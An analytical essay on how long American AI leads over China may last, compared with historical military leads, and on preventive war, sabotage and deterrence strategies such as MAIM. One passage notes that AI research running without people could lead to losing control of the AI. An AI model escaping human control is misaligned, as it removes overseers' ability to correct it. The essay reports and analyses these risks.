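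A paper doesn't include the trained model, the data or the chips, and it tends to leave out failed experiments, which the follower may have to repeat. A follower can read a paper in an afternoon but needs months to turn it into a competitive model. The leader could slow this copying by no longer publishing, but that would also hinder its own researchers, who learn from one another's papers. Some methods are hard to copy even when everyone knows about them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which a rival could match only with a comparable number of users.

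Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Dotterrer estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of about three each year, so training that costs $90 million now would cost $30 million in a year and $10 million in two. He adds that frontier abilities reach consumer-grade hardware within about twelve months, which matters for drones and other equipment that can't depend on a data centre. These savings help a follower reach last year's frontier, but the leader can also use them to move further ahead.

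Individual models can need even less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with less than a hundredth of the computing power that the American company xAI had used for Grok 4 four months earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch calls its estimate of Grok 4's computing power speculative. Grok 4 may also have been an inefficient model, since OpenAI's GPT-5 beat it with far less computing power too.

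### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights gives rivals everything the model can do on the day of release. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, outside developers made improved versions within weeks. Recipients don't get the training data or the expertise to build the next model, and they still need hardware to run this one. The published Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would alone fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. A government can easily afford that much hardware, but it is far too much to put on a truck or a drone.

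Downloading open models does little to help China catch up with the United States now, because the strongest open models are Chinese. The best American open model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models are more useful to other countries, because even one with no leading AI company can download a model three months behind the frontier. American export rules don't cover models that Chinese companies publish.

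### Distillation

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers and any visible reasoning steps, and trains its own model to reproduce them. This spares the follower much of the expensive work of finding good answers. Elbaum calls distillation a major reason why the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed.

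In 2023, a Stanford team spent $600 using answers from an OpenAI model to teach Meta's Llama to follow instructions, and the result did so about as well as the OpenAI model. Elbaum illustrates the savings from distillation by comparing that $600 with the $82,000 spent to train Llama. The comparison makes distillation look cheaper than it is, because the Stanford team started with Llama and the $600 covered only the last step of training.

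Distillation transfers the abilities that the follower's questions bring out, and possibly little else. Public American models usually refuse to write working cyber-attacks, so they provide few examples to copy. This may be why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than in general rankings. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as an explanation.

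A follower that relies on distillation, or training its own model on the leader's answers, can start only when it gets access to the leader's model. If collecting the answers and training on them takes three months, the follower stays at least three months behind what the leader has released, and further behind what the leader keeps to itself. Companies can lengthen the delay by hiding their models' reasoning steps and closing accounts that appear to be harvesting answers. They can't prevent copying entirely while selling access to millions of customers, because a copier's questions can look like any other customer's.

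### Theft and recruitment

A thief who copies the weights gets abilities that the developer has never released, including any blocked in the public version. Sending a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at one byte per parameter, over a 100-megabit connection would take about two and a half days. Developers can slow a thief by limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights and by watching for unusual transfers. Catching the thief may prevent the theft, but a successful theft erases the clock-time lead in that model within days.

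At the pace of progress in late 2026, model weights stolen in January would be outdated by the following January, and the thief would have to steal again or learn to build a successor. Stolen training methods stay useful longer, but the thief needs enough chips to use them. Successful thefts may never become public, so it is hard to say how much they have contributed to Chinese progress.

Rivals can recruit people who know things that rarely appear in papers, such as which approaches failed and how engineers keep a huge training run from breaking down. A new employee can explain this in the first week, although the team may need months to apply it. The recruit's knowledge of unreleased models also goes out of date. Governments can slow recruitment through visa policy, and employers can slow it by paying more, but people who do leave take their knowledge with them.

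China depends less on foreign-trained staff than it used to. China's share of top AI researchers rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, according to figures cited by Dotterrer. Almost half of the roughly 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's R1 paper had studied only in China. Preventing Chinese researchers from returning home would therefore slow China's laboratories less than it once might have.

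### Chips and export controls

A rival that buys or smuggles chips gains the capacity to train and run models. It still needs the ideas behind them, but a rival with good researchers can get those elsewhere. Getting the chips takes weeks or months, and building a data centre to hold them can take longer. Electricity is less of a constraint for China, which according to Dotterrer has more than twice the generating capacity of the United States and is adding to it fifteen times as fast.

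The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but in December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. At the time, eighteen of the world's twenty largest AI chip clusters mainly used chips of that generation, so the decision gave these customers access to hardware good enough to train leading models. Chinese buyers can still smuggle in chips that remain restricted. Elbaum notes that Congress has been advancing a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking machines, which would slow China's efforts to replace American chips with its own.

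Chip export controls limit how many experiments the follower can run with a copied idea and how many copies of the finished model it can use, but they can't stop a paper or a set of a model's answers from crossing a border. They also work slowly, because chips that a country already owns keep running for years.

### What the gap means for armed forces

The gap in public benchmark scores can understate the military gap. Raschka compares only public models, and he warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If an American company gave its government each new model two months before releasing it, a three-month public gap could mean a five-month military gap. Chinese companies may also hold models back, so the military gap would be wider than the public one only if American companies held theirs back for longer.

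Benchmarks also score one attempt at a time, while a war might require thousands of models working at once. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. With identical models, the United States could then run nine times as many copies to search for flaws in enemy software or sort through satellite images. A rival with more efficient models could offset some of this advantage. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost up to 53% less than a comparable American model, though on one test it cost 41% more. If price reflects computing power, a rival whose models cost half as much per task would reduce a nine-to-one advantage to four and a half to one. Secret operational data, which no public test includes, could widen the gap again.

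In other cases the benchmark gap overstates the military one. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing its weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The Chinese government could ask for the version without that change, or train the ability back in, so Chinese hackers may have a more capable model than the public one. An older model is also good enough for many jobs. On one mathematics contest in CAISI's suite, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. If summarising intelligence reports is similarly easy for both, an army loses little by using the weaker model and may gain more by fielding it sooner.

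### Can computing power keep the leader ahead?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri disputes what he calls the "durable lead" assumption, that a burst of speed gives a country a lasting advantage. He says AI spreads so quickly that the gap closes in months. Elbaum agrees that the American lead has weakened and thinks chip controls are not enough to preserve it because of distillation.

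Parrack thinks the real American advantage is in computing power and that a few months of research matter less. As AI takes over more of the work, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel, as well as more AI workers for the economy and the armed forces. A rival can't get that capacity by copying a paper or distilling a model. Parrack also considers whether China might pool its chips while American companies compete. If America had nine units of computing power to China's one, and five American companies split the nine equally, each would have 1.8 units, less than twice as much as a single Chinese project.

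A rough calculation suggests that computing power has not been decisive so far. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a country with a ninth of the leader's computing power would need two years to match the leader's current level with the chips it has. Chinese models are only three to eight months behind American ones. Distillation may help explain the shorter lag. American companies also use much of their computing power to serve customers, so their advantage in training may be much smaller than nine to one.

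But the American lead has not disappeared. Epoch AI found that American companies had developed every model at the frontier since 2023, and the smallest gap it recorded was four months. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible. So Abiri is right that rivals soon copy any particular ability, but this doesn't mean the leader loses its position. A steady gap can even become more important if AI improves faster, because each month of lead then represents more capability.

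Which side is right about the future depends on how much of China's progress relies on American models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China could do with its own chips, people and data from what it gets through distillation, smuggling and espionage. If copying matters most, cutting off access should widen the gap within a generation or two of models. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, which is what we would expect after a crackdown on distillation if Elbaum is right. But export controls were putting pressure on the same companies, so we could not tell from a wider gap which restriction had caused it.

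A model that American companies used only internally would provide a cleaner test, because rivals couldn't distil it. If Chinese laboratories matched it as quickly as they match public models, they must have done so through their own research or theft. Automating AI research will also test Parrack's argument. If more chips mean more AI researchers, the gap should widen as AI does more of the work, even if every useful paper remains public. Measurements up to December 2026 don't yet show the gap widening in this way.

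## How earlier military leads ended

Nobody yet knows how long leads in AI will last, but many older military leads have ended. The table gives dates for six of them, from the leader's first test or use to the main rival's first comparable step.

| Lead | Leader's first | Rival's first | Length | What it won | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US test, July 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | 49 months | Helped force Japan's surrender; confidence to defend western Europe | Soviet research and spying |
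| Hydrogen bomb | US test, November 1952 | Soviet test, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 36 months | No clear political gain | Soviet research |
| Dreadnought battleship | British ship in service, December 1906 | German ship in service, October 1909 | 34 months | A head start in building | Copying |
| Tank | British attack, September 1916 | German attack, March 1918 | 18 months | Local breakthroughs | Countermeasures, then better German use |
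| Precision strike | US air campaign, January 1991 | Russian cruise missiles in Syria, October 2015 | Nearly 25 years | Several quick victories over weaker states | Copying and cheap commercial parts |
| Drone upgrades in Ukraine | Either side, since 2022 | The other side | Often weeks | Short local advantages | Countermeasures |

The lengths of these leads are only roughly comparable, because a ship in service is ready to fight, while a country that has tested one bomb may be years away from a useful arsenal.

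### The atomic monopoly

The Soviet Union's late start accounts for most of the 49 months between the first American and Soviet atomic tests. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) describes how the American project spent three years under a badly run committee with little money. Once the government had fully committed, it spent $1.8 billion in three years, more than a hundred times as much as in the previous three. The Soviet project had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, according to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

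The Americans took about three years to go from full commitment to their first atomic bomb test, and the Soviets took about four. The Soviets were four years behind because they began in earnest three years later and took a year longer, in a country that the war had devastated.

The Soviets had help from spies inside the American and British projects. They also found uranium in defeated Germany, and the head of their programme believed it brought their first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The United States and Britain had tried to corner the uranium supply. By the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, but Ord points out that low-grade ore was too common for this to work in the long run.

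The first Soviet atomic test came 20 months after Moscow's target date, but several years before the CIA had thought likely. American officials badly overestimated the length of their lead, even though they were dealing with a single weapon that either worked or didn't.

The United States also had very few bombs. Declassified totals from the US Department of Energy put the stockpile at 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives higher figures, including 32 for 1947 and 110 for 1948, but in both series the country added most of its bombs in the last two years of its monopoly. In early 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled.

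In May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry but do little to break the population's will to fight, and might even strengthen it (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). By the DOE count, the United States didn't have 70 bombs until the final year of its monopoly. When American commanders approved a war plan in December 1949, they still expected the Allies to lose most of western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and eventually fight their way back onto the continent much as they had in 1944.

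The American atomic monopoly had political value. Holloway argues that it gave the United States the confidence to promise to defend western Europe in the NATO treaty of April 1949. During the Berlin crisis of 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe to signal a nuclear threat, although those aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. But the bomb also made Stalin more stubborn, because he feared that any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. The monopoly did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on the rest of eastern Europe.

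Analysts still dispute how much coercive power a nuclear advantage gives. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) rejects the evidence that supporters of superiority usually cite from four later crises, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Those crises are weak evidence of how much power the monopoly gave, because the weaker side in each had nuclear weapons or an ally with them.

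### Superiority as a "wasting asset"

Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly before it ended. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who expressed the logic of a preventive war against Stalin. Gentile found similar thinking among American officers. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in a 1950 interview and lost his job for it. Preventive war never became official policy, and Truman later wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace".

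The historian Marc Trachtenberg called American nuclear superiority between 1949 and 1954 a "wasting asset", meaning one that loses value over time. A government with such an asset has a reason to use it soon. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, describes NSC-68, a strategy paper of April 1950, as an attempt to do so. It proposed building a military advantage so large that the United States could push back Soviet power without fighting.

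American rearmament began in late 1950, after the Korean War broke out, and took two years to transform the military balance. By then Truman was about to leave office. His successor, Eisenhower, reduced military spending, and Eisenhower's secretary of state opposed an aggressive policy. By the end of 1954 the United States had settled for defending what it had.

The American advantage in usable weapons was probably greater after the nuclear monopoly ended than during it. The United States had nine bombs in 1946, when planners who counted the lead from the first test would have expected it to be most valuable. By June 1950 it had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them. The Soviet Union could then reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way missions or by smuggling bombs into harbours.

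*The Cold War and After* (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of a later book by Trachtenberg, discusses how far to trust this kind of history. Jervis says Trachtenberg shows that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars had realised. Betts thinks Trachtenberg is a little too sympathetic to that impulse. Jervis also doubts that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg makes them look, since they often improvise and follow contradictory policies. If Jervis is right, a country can lose its lead simply because its government never agrees on what to do with it.

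American restraint was not inevitable. *Assessing Nuclear Competitions in the 21st Century* (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, 2010) quotes Trachtenberg's complaint that people now wrongly assume nuclear war was "unthinkable" in the 1950s. Eisenhower told his advisers in 1953 that he wanted to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons, and his administration hinted that it might use them in Korea. He later credited those threats with the armistice, but Holloway, drawing on Russian archives, thinks Stalin's death in March 1953 was the key event.

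### The hydrogen bomb

On 1 November 1952 the United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. The Soviet Union tested what Holloway calls an intermediate type nine months later, in August 1953. It did not show that it had mastered the full design until November 1955, three years after the American test.

The length of the lead also depends on which American test is counted. The 1952 device was the size of a small building, and no bomber could have carried it. The Soviets caught up about 20 months after the American tests of spring 1954, which led to bombs that aircraft could carry. Someone could pick nine months to show that nuclear leads were getting shorter, or three years to show the opposite. Published estimates of the gap between AI models allow the same kind of choice.

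The American lead in hydrogen bombs lost its political value before the Soviet Union caught up technically. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, four months before the Soviet Union tested the full design, Eisenhower warned the Soviet leaders that any country using such weapons risked destroying itself. Khrushchev later recalled that he went home encouraged because he had realised that "our enemies probably feared us as much as we feared them". The Soviet Union already had weaker nuclear weapons that could do terrible damage, so it could deter the United States without matching the best American bomb.

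### Dreadnoughts and tanks

HMS Dreadnought carried ten heavy guns of the same size and was faster than any earlier battleship. It made every existing battleship look obsolete, including those of the Royal Navy, which had the most. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Horowitz's 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, reports his finding that this helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority. Germany had no large, outdated fleet to replace or abandon.

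Suppose, using invented figures, that Britain has 40 old battleships and Germany has 20, and the dreadnought makes all 60 useless. Britain then builds four dreadnoughts a year, while Germany starts three years later and builds three a year. After six years Britain leads by 24 to 9, above its old ratio of two to one. After nine years the ratio is back to two to one, at 36 to 18, and it keeps falling. Inventing the dreadnought gave Britain a larger lead for a few years but erased the advantage it had built up over decades.

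HMS Dreadnought made Britain's own older battleships obsolete, but Britain kept building and still had a larger dreadnought fleet than Germany when war began in 1914. A state that leads in AI and owns thousands of crewed aircraft and dozens of expensive warships would face the same problem if cheap autonomous weapons made them obsolete, because it would have the most to write off.

The tank is a clearer case of an inventor losing its advantage. Britain first used tanks on 15 September 1916. Germany built only about 20 of its own, and they did not fight until March 1918. But its army countered British tanks by widening trenches, moving field guns forward and issuing a rifle that could pierce armour. At Cambrai in November 1917, massed British tanks broke through the German lines, but German counter-attacks retook most of the ground within three weeks.

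Britain invented the tank, but by May 1940 it had lost whatever advantage that had given it. Britain and France together had more tanks than Germany, many with thicker armour. Germany grouped its tanks in armoured divisions with their own infantry, artillery and engineers, and gave them radios so that commanders could redirect them during a battle. France had scattered many of its tanks among infantry units. The German plan for France was a gamble, as Weisiger stresses, so the victory doesn't reliably show how much better Germany used its tanks.

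### Precision strike after 1991

The American lead in precision strike lasted far longer than any of these. The United States demonstrated its guided weapons in the Gulf War of 1991, and for more than two decades no rival could find and hit distant targets on a similar scale. The lead helped NATO force Serbian troops out of Kosovo in 1999 without losing anyone to enemy fire, and helped American forces reach Baghdad in three weeks in 2003.

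Guided bombs were the easiest part of the capability to buy. A country also needed satellites, reconnaissance aircraft, refuelling tankers, stealth or some other way past air defences, and staffs that could identify targets from images overnight. Few governments could afford all of this, and fewer still had crews with experience of using it in war. Countermeasures reduced the value of the lead but didn't end it. In Kosovo, Serbian troops hid their armour and set out decoys, and most of their tanks survived 78 days of bombing.

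The lead in precision strike also lasted partly because the Soviet Union, the one rival that might have kept up, broke apart in December 1991, and Russia spent the following decade in economic trouble. If the Soviet Union had stayed intact and well funded, the lead might have been much shorter. Anyone who uses precision strike as a model for AI has to explain why China would drop out of the race in the same way.

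The lead has no obvious end date. One candidate is October 2015, when Russia fired cruise missiles at Syria, though it fired only a small number. Cheap drones did more to spread the ability to strike accurately. In an interview, *AI & Drones* (Gardels), Eric Schmidt says armies used to choose between firing a lot of inaccurate artillery and firing a few expensive guided weapons. Inexpensive sensors, satellite navigation and drones now let them have both, which he calls "precision mass". The United States contributed to this in May 2000, when it stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. Commercial parts eventually gave rivals a way to hit the same targets without copying the stealth bomber.

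### Drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides copy and counter each other's drones so quickly that most technical advantages are brief. Early in the war, pilots flew small attack drones by radio, watching through an onboard camera. Both armies responded with jammers, which drown out the radio link so that the pilot loses the video or control of the drone. Pilots switched to other frequencies, and the armies began jamming those too.

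Drone makers then found two ways round the jammers. One was to send the pilot's commands through a thin glass fibre that the drone unwinds behind it as it flies, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. Russian units began using these drones during 2024, and Ukraine soon adopted them. But the spool adds weight and limits range, and the fibre can snag or break.

Onboard autonomy is the other solution. The pilot chooses a target, and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight, when jamming is usually worst. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces had begun deploying Bumblebee drones with this ability by early 2025 and had flown more than 1,000 combat missions with them by that spring. The enemy can study any drone that lands intact in its territory, and Russian specialists have examined captured Bumblebees and praised their components.

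Soldiers now hang nets over roads, weld cages onto vehicles, carry shotguns and launch interceptor drones, none of which depends on jamming a radio link. Smoke and decoys can also confuse a drone that steers by its camera.

Ruzic describes Russia and Ukraine both adapting within weeks. ZALA, which makes Russia's Lancet attack drone, responds that quickly when operators complain about range, warheads or vulnerable communications, and Ukraine's Brave1 programme moves civilian technology into combat just as fast. Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment, and a British minister has called for cutting procurement times from six years to two. The comparison is a little unfair, because a new antenna for an existing drone is a much smaller job than a new aircraft, and German contractors already send software updates to the front based on combat reports.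 But an army that needs years to approve a change will spend most of a war using equipment its enemy has learned to defeat.

Suppose that in a contest like this, Blue introduces a new trick every 12 weeks and Red needs six weeks to counter each one. Blue then has an advantage half the time. If Blue can produce a trick every six weeks, it always has one that Red hasn't countered. AI could help Blue design and test changes faster, but it could do the same for Red. If Blue's time falls to six weeks and Red's to three, Blue again has an advantage only half the time. A lead in AI helps here only if it speeds up the leader's changes more than the follower's, and both sides still have to manufacture the parts and get them to the front.

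Schmidt expects jamming to push every serious military towards autonomy, since a drone that loses contact with its operator must either finish the attack alone or fail. He is probably right about the direction, but he has a stake in it because he funded the Bumblebee. He also points out that Russia aims to make 1,000 Shahed attack drones a day, while Lockheed Martin made 600 Patriot interceptors in all of the previous year. The real imbalance is smaller because defenders use cheaper weapons than Patriots against most Shaheds, but a defence that works can still be too expensive to sustain.

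### Which of these protections AI has

The longest leads were protected by some combination of high cost, organisational difficulty, secrecy and the lack of a cheap counter. AI has some of these protections, but they are weaker against China than against most other countries.

Cost kept most countries from building nuclear weapons. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about one American in a thousand, and separating uranium took about 60% of its budget. Horowitz found that the expense slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and that falling costs later allowed more countries to build them. Training a leading AI model is also expensive, but China can afford it, and the computing power needed to reach any given level keeps falling. China also isn't starting late, as the Soviet Union did. Without the three years the Soviet Union lost before its crash programme, the atomic lead would have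 been closer to one year than to four.

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium. Uranium ore from Germany saved the Soviets about a year on their reactor, so denying them the ore might have extended the American nuclear monopoly by up to a year, if the reactor was the step holding up their bomb. Chip controls could plausibly delay a rival by a similar amount, or by more, since a country needs chips to run its models as well as to train them.

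Secrecy protects AI less well than it protected the atomic bomb, and even then it was imperfect. By the spring of 1939, physicists had published the discovery of fission and, over Leo Szilard's objections, the evidence for a chain reaction. The bombing of Hiroshima then showed every government that a bomb would work. A company that releases an AI model or announces a test score likewise shows rivals what is possible, and rivals can also train their own models on a released model's outputs.

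The difficulty of organising a military to use AI protects a lead in it, but the inventor may not be the one who benefits, as the tank showed. Militaries took years to learn precision strike and carrier warfare, and most navies chose to counter carriers with submarines and missiles instead of building their own.

Many military uses of AI can be countered cheaply, which was not true of the atomic bomb. A net can stop a drone, a software patch can block a cyber-attack, and decoys can waste the missiles of an army that is good at finding targets. Each counter works only against a particular use, so a leader could stay ahead as long as it finds new uses faster than its rival finds counters.

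People who expect a short lead in AI to be decisive can reasonably object to all these comparisons because AI speeds up AI research, whereas atomic bombs and dreadnoughts did not help anyone design or build the next ones. We can't tell from the historical cases how much difference that will make.

These six cases are also famous ones, which makes them a poor sample. Historians remember the dreadnought and the bomb because they caused arms races between strong states, where a rival can catch up. The list leaves out the colonial wars in which European armies with machine guns overwhelmed people who could not make them. It also leaves out leads that achieved very little. In September 1944 Germany began firing V-2s, the first long-range ballistic missiles, and surrendered eight months later even though no other country could match them or shoot them down.

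## How the leader might use or extend a temporary lead

Some American officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs because they feared what it would do once it had them. The US government chose not to, but any government that expects to lose a military lead faces a similar temptation to start a *preventive war*, which is a war that a state starts because it expects to be in a worse position later.

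### Why a closing lead creates pressure to act

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on who would win should both prefer a deal that reflects the likely result. When power is shifting, a *commitment problem* can prevent that deal. The weaker side may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is strong. The political scientist James Fearon gave this as one explanation for war between rational governments in 1995, and Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power are a common cause of the problem.

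Suppose a leader and a follower are dividing something worth 1 in each of two periods, such as control of a disputed sea. A war today would settle both periods. The leader expects to win a share of 0.9 in each and to lose 0.1 from the fighting itself, so war is worth 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. If the leader stays at peace, the follower can offer it at most the whole prize today, worth 1, and tomorrow the leader will get only the share that its strength can then command. War is therefore the better choice if that share will be below 0.7. If the share falls to 0.5, for example, peace is worth at most 1.5. If it falls only to 0.8, peace is worth up to 1.8, and the leader can do better by waiting.

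Both sides would gain from a binding deal that gave the leader 0.9 in each period without a fight. The leader would get 1.8 instead of 1.7, and the follower would keep its 0.2 and avoid the costs of war. But if the follower will be strong enough to keep half in the second period, the leader can't rely on it to hand over 0.9 then.

A steady lead does not create this pressure. If the follower stays a year behind and that lead keeps its military value, the leader's share remains 0.9 and peace is worth up to 1.9. The leader has a reason to fight only if it expects its bargaining power to fall a long way.

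Nuclear weapons make war less attractive because the rival might retaliate. Suppose war also carries a 3% chance of retaliation that would inflict a loss of 10 on the leader, five times everything at stake. This lowers the expected value of war by 0.3, to 1.4, so peace is better even if the leader's share later falls to half. A government that believed AI could disarm its rival would estimate the chance of retaliation at much less than 3%, and might then choose war.

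### A follower that fears being left behind for good

The follower may feel more pressure to attack than the leader. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the race for AGI. A state that had AGI might attack to preserve its advantage, but a state might also attack because it expected a rival to become far more powerful. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race say, China would be rational to see an American project as a threat to its existence.

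*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how a temporary lead might become permanent. Once automated research had widened its lead, the leader could interfere with rivals' AI projects while building up its own economy, industry and eventually armed forces.

Suppose a follower expects a 0.3 share of the prize in each period if it fights now, with the same loss of 0.1 from fighting, and a 0.05 share in every later period if it waits. With two periods, fighting is worth 0.5. The leader could prevent war by giving up today's whole prize, which would leave the follower with 1.05. But if the war would settle the shares for today and the next ten periods, fighting is worth 11 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 3.2, while peace is worth at most 1 + 10 × 0.05 = 1.5. The follower then prefers a war that it will probably lose. Mueller compares such desperation to Japan's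 in 1941.

### What a leader could do short of war

A leader could use *coercive bargaining*, threatening harm unless its rival gives something up, such as its largest AI projects. The rival must believe the threat and expect that giving in will end the demands. Fearon, now writing about AGI in the same collection, argues that even meeting both conditions would gain a leader little against a nuclear power, because a government facing a threat to something vital can respond by raising the risk of nuclear war. He expects early users of AGI to gain at most some marginal territory. A rival can also drag out the talks while it catches up. The leader has its own commitment problem too, because a rival that gave up its AI projects would be less able to refuse the next demand.

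Sabotage could slow the rival without its agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that leading AI projects are easy targets because their data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The leader needs access and good intelligence about which targets matter, and the rival can spread its work over more sites, keep backups and retaliate.

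If the leader attacks a follower's project, retaliation in kind is a particular danger because the leader has more to lose. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly accept a smaller loss to inflict a larger one on the leader. If a cyber-attack delays the follower's project by four months and the response delays the leader's by six, the lead shrinks by two months. A covert attack might escape retaliation, but Mueller expects attacks small enough to hide will often do less damage.

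Denying the rival chips or access to models is less likely to cause immediate violence, but the leader needs to control the supply and have its allies' help. The rival can smuggle chips, copy models, or build its own versions of either. It may also take the denial as evidence that the leader means to keep it weaker permanently, which would give it more reason to attack.

The leader could instead trade its lead for an agreement while it still has something the rival wants. In the first example, any deal that reliably kept the leader's later share above 0.7 would remove its reason to fight. Such a deal needs terms that both sides can check. The rival can also cheat, or stall until it no longer needs what the leader is offering. Mueller advises making benefits continuous and conditional on good behaviour. For example, a leader might supply computing power month by month and stop if inspectors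 found a banned project. Handing over a trained model would give up that leverage at once.

Checking compliance would be difficult because military and civilian AI are often the same software, and inspectors would need to see a country's military and commercial secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, propose that an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies agree to make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for example by giving them separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. That could work for the software in a drone, but it seems less promising for a general model that its owner can switch from office work to hacking.

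### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a policy based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covertly degrading its training runs and, if that fails, by attacking its data centres. The authors hope the threat will discourage such bids. They also want governments to discuss what would provoke sabotage, agree on an escalation ladder and let each other verify what their projects are doing.

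The main trigger Hendrycks and Khoja propose is AI research that runs without people. They think this is the most likely route to dominance, and that it could also lead to losing control of the AI. Their case rests on the commitment problem, though they don't use the term. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would struggle to observe how close a rival was to superintelligence. If they can't tell, they may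 attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their policy, and that deterrence can work without precise thresholds. American generals, for example, have never specified how bad a cyber-attack on the power grid would have to be to trigger a nuclear response, and nobody has tested them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a blackout is visible, while research is automated gradually and inside a company. Even METR's evaluators, who saw Anthropic's confidential material, were unsure how to interpret some of it.

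Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that the threat of sabotage would not deter a determined state, because successful sabotage would take away only the project, which the state would also lose by stopping voluntarily. If sabotage works 60% of the time, for example, a state that carries on still has a 40% chance of keeping its project, while one that stops has none. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose a less alarming way to develop AI. That is plausible, but slowing a rival's project achieves much less than deterring it.

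They compare the policy to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and the comparison looks less encouraging since the war of 2026. Sabotaging a Chinese or American project would mean attacking a nuclear power over something its government considered vital. The Australian Lowy Institute has published a bleaker objection, that nuclear deterrence itself might fail if governments came to see losing the race as worse than mutual destruction.

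### Preparing to live with a rival's lead

RAND's "Rideout" strategy calls for the United States to make its own AI projects harder to disrupt, instead of keeping everyone's vulnerable, and to quickly develop counters to whatever AI-enabled weapons its rivals produce. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), who propose it in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to avoid disaster whichever country gets ahead. They don't propose to win the race or slow it down.

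The follower's calculation shows why this could reduce the risk of war. The follower preferred to fight because it expected a share of only 0.05 in each later period. If better defences assured it of 0.25, peace would be worth up to 1 + 10 × 0.25 = 3.5, more than the 3.2 it expected from war, even though the leader would still be ahead.

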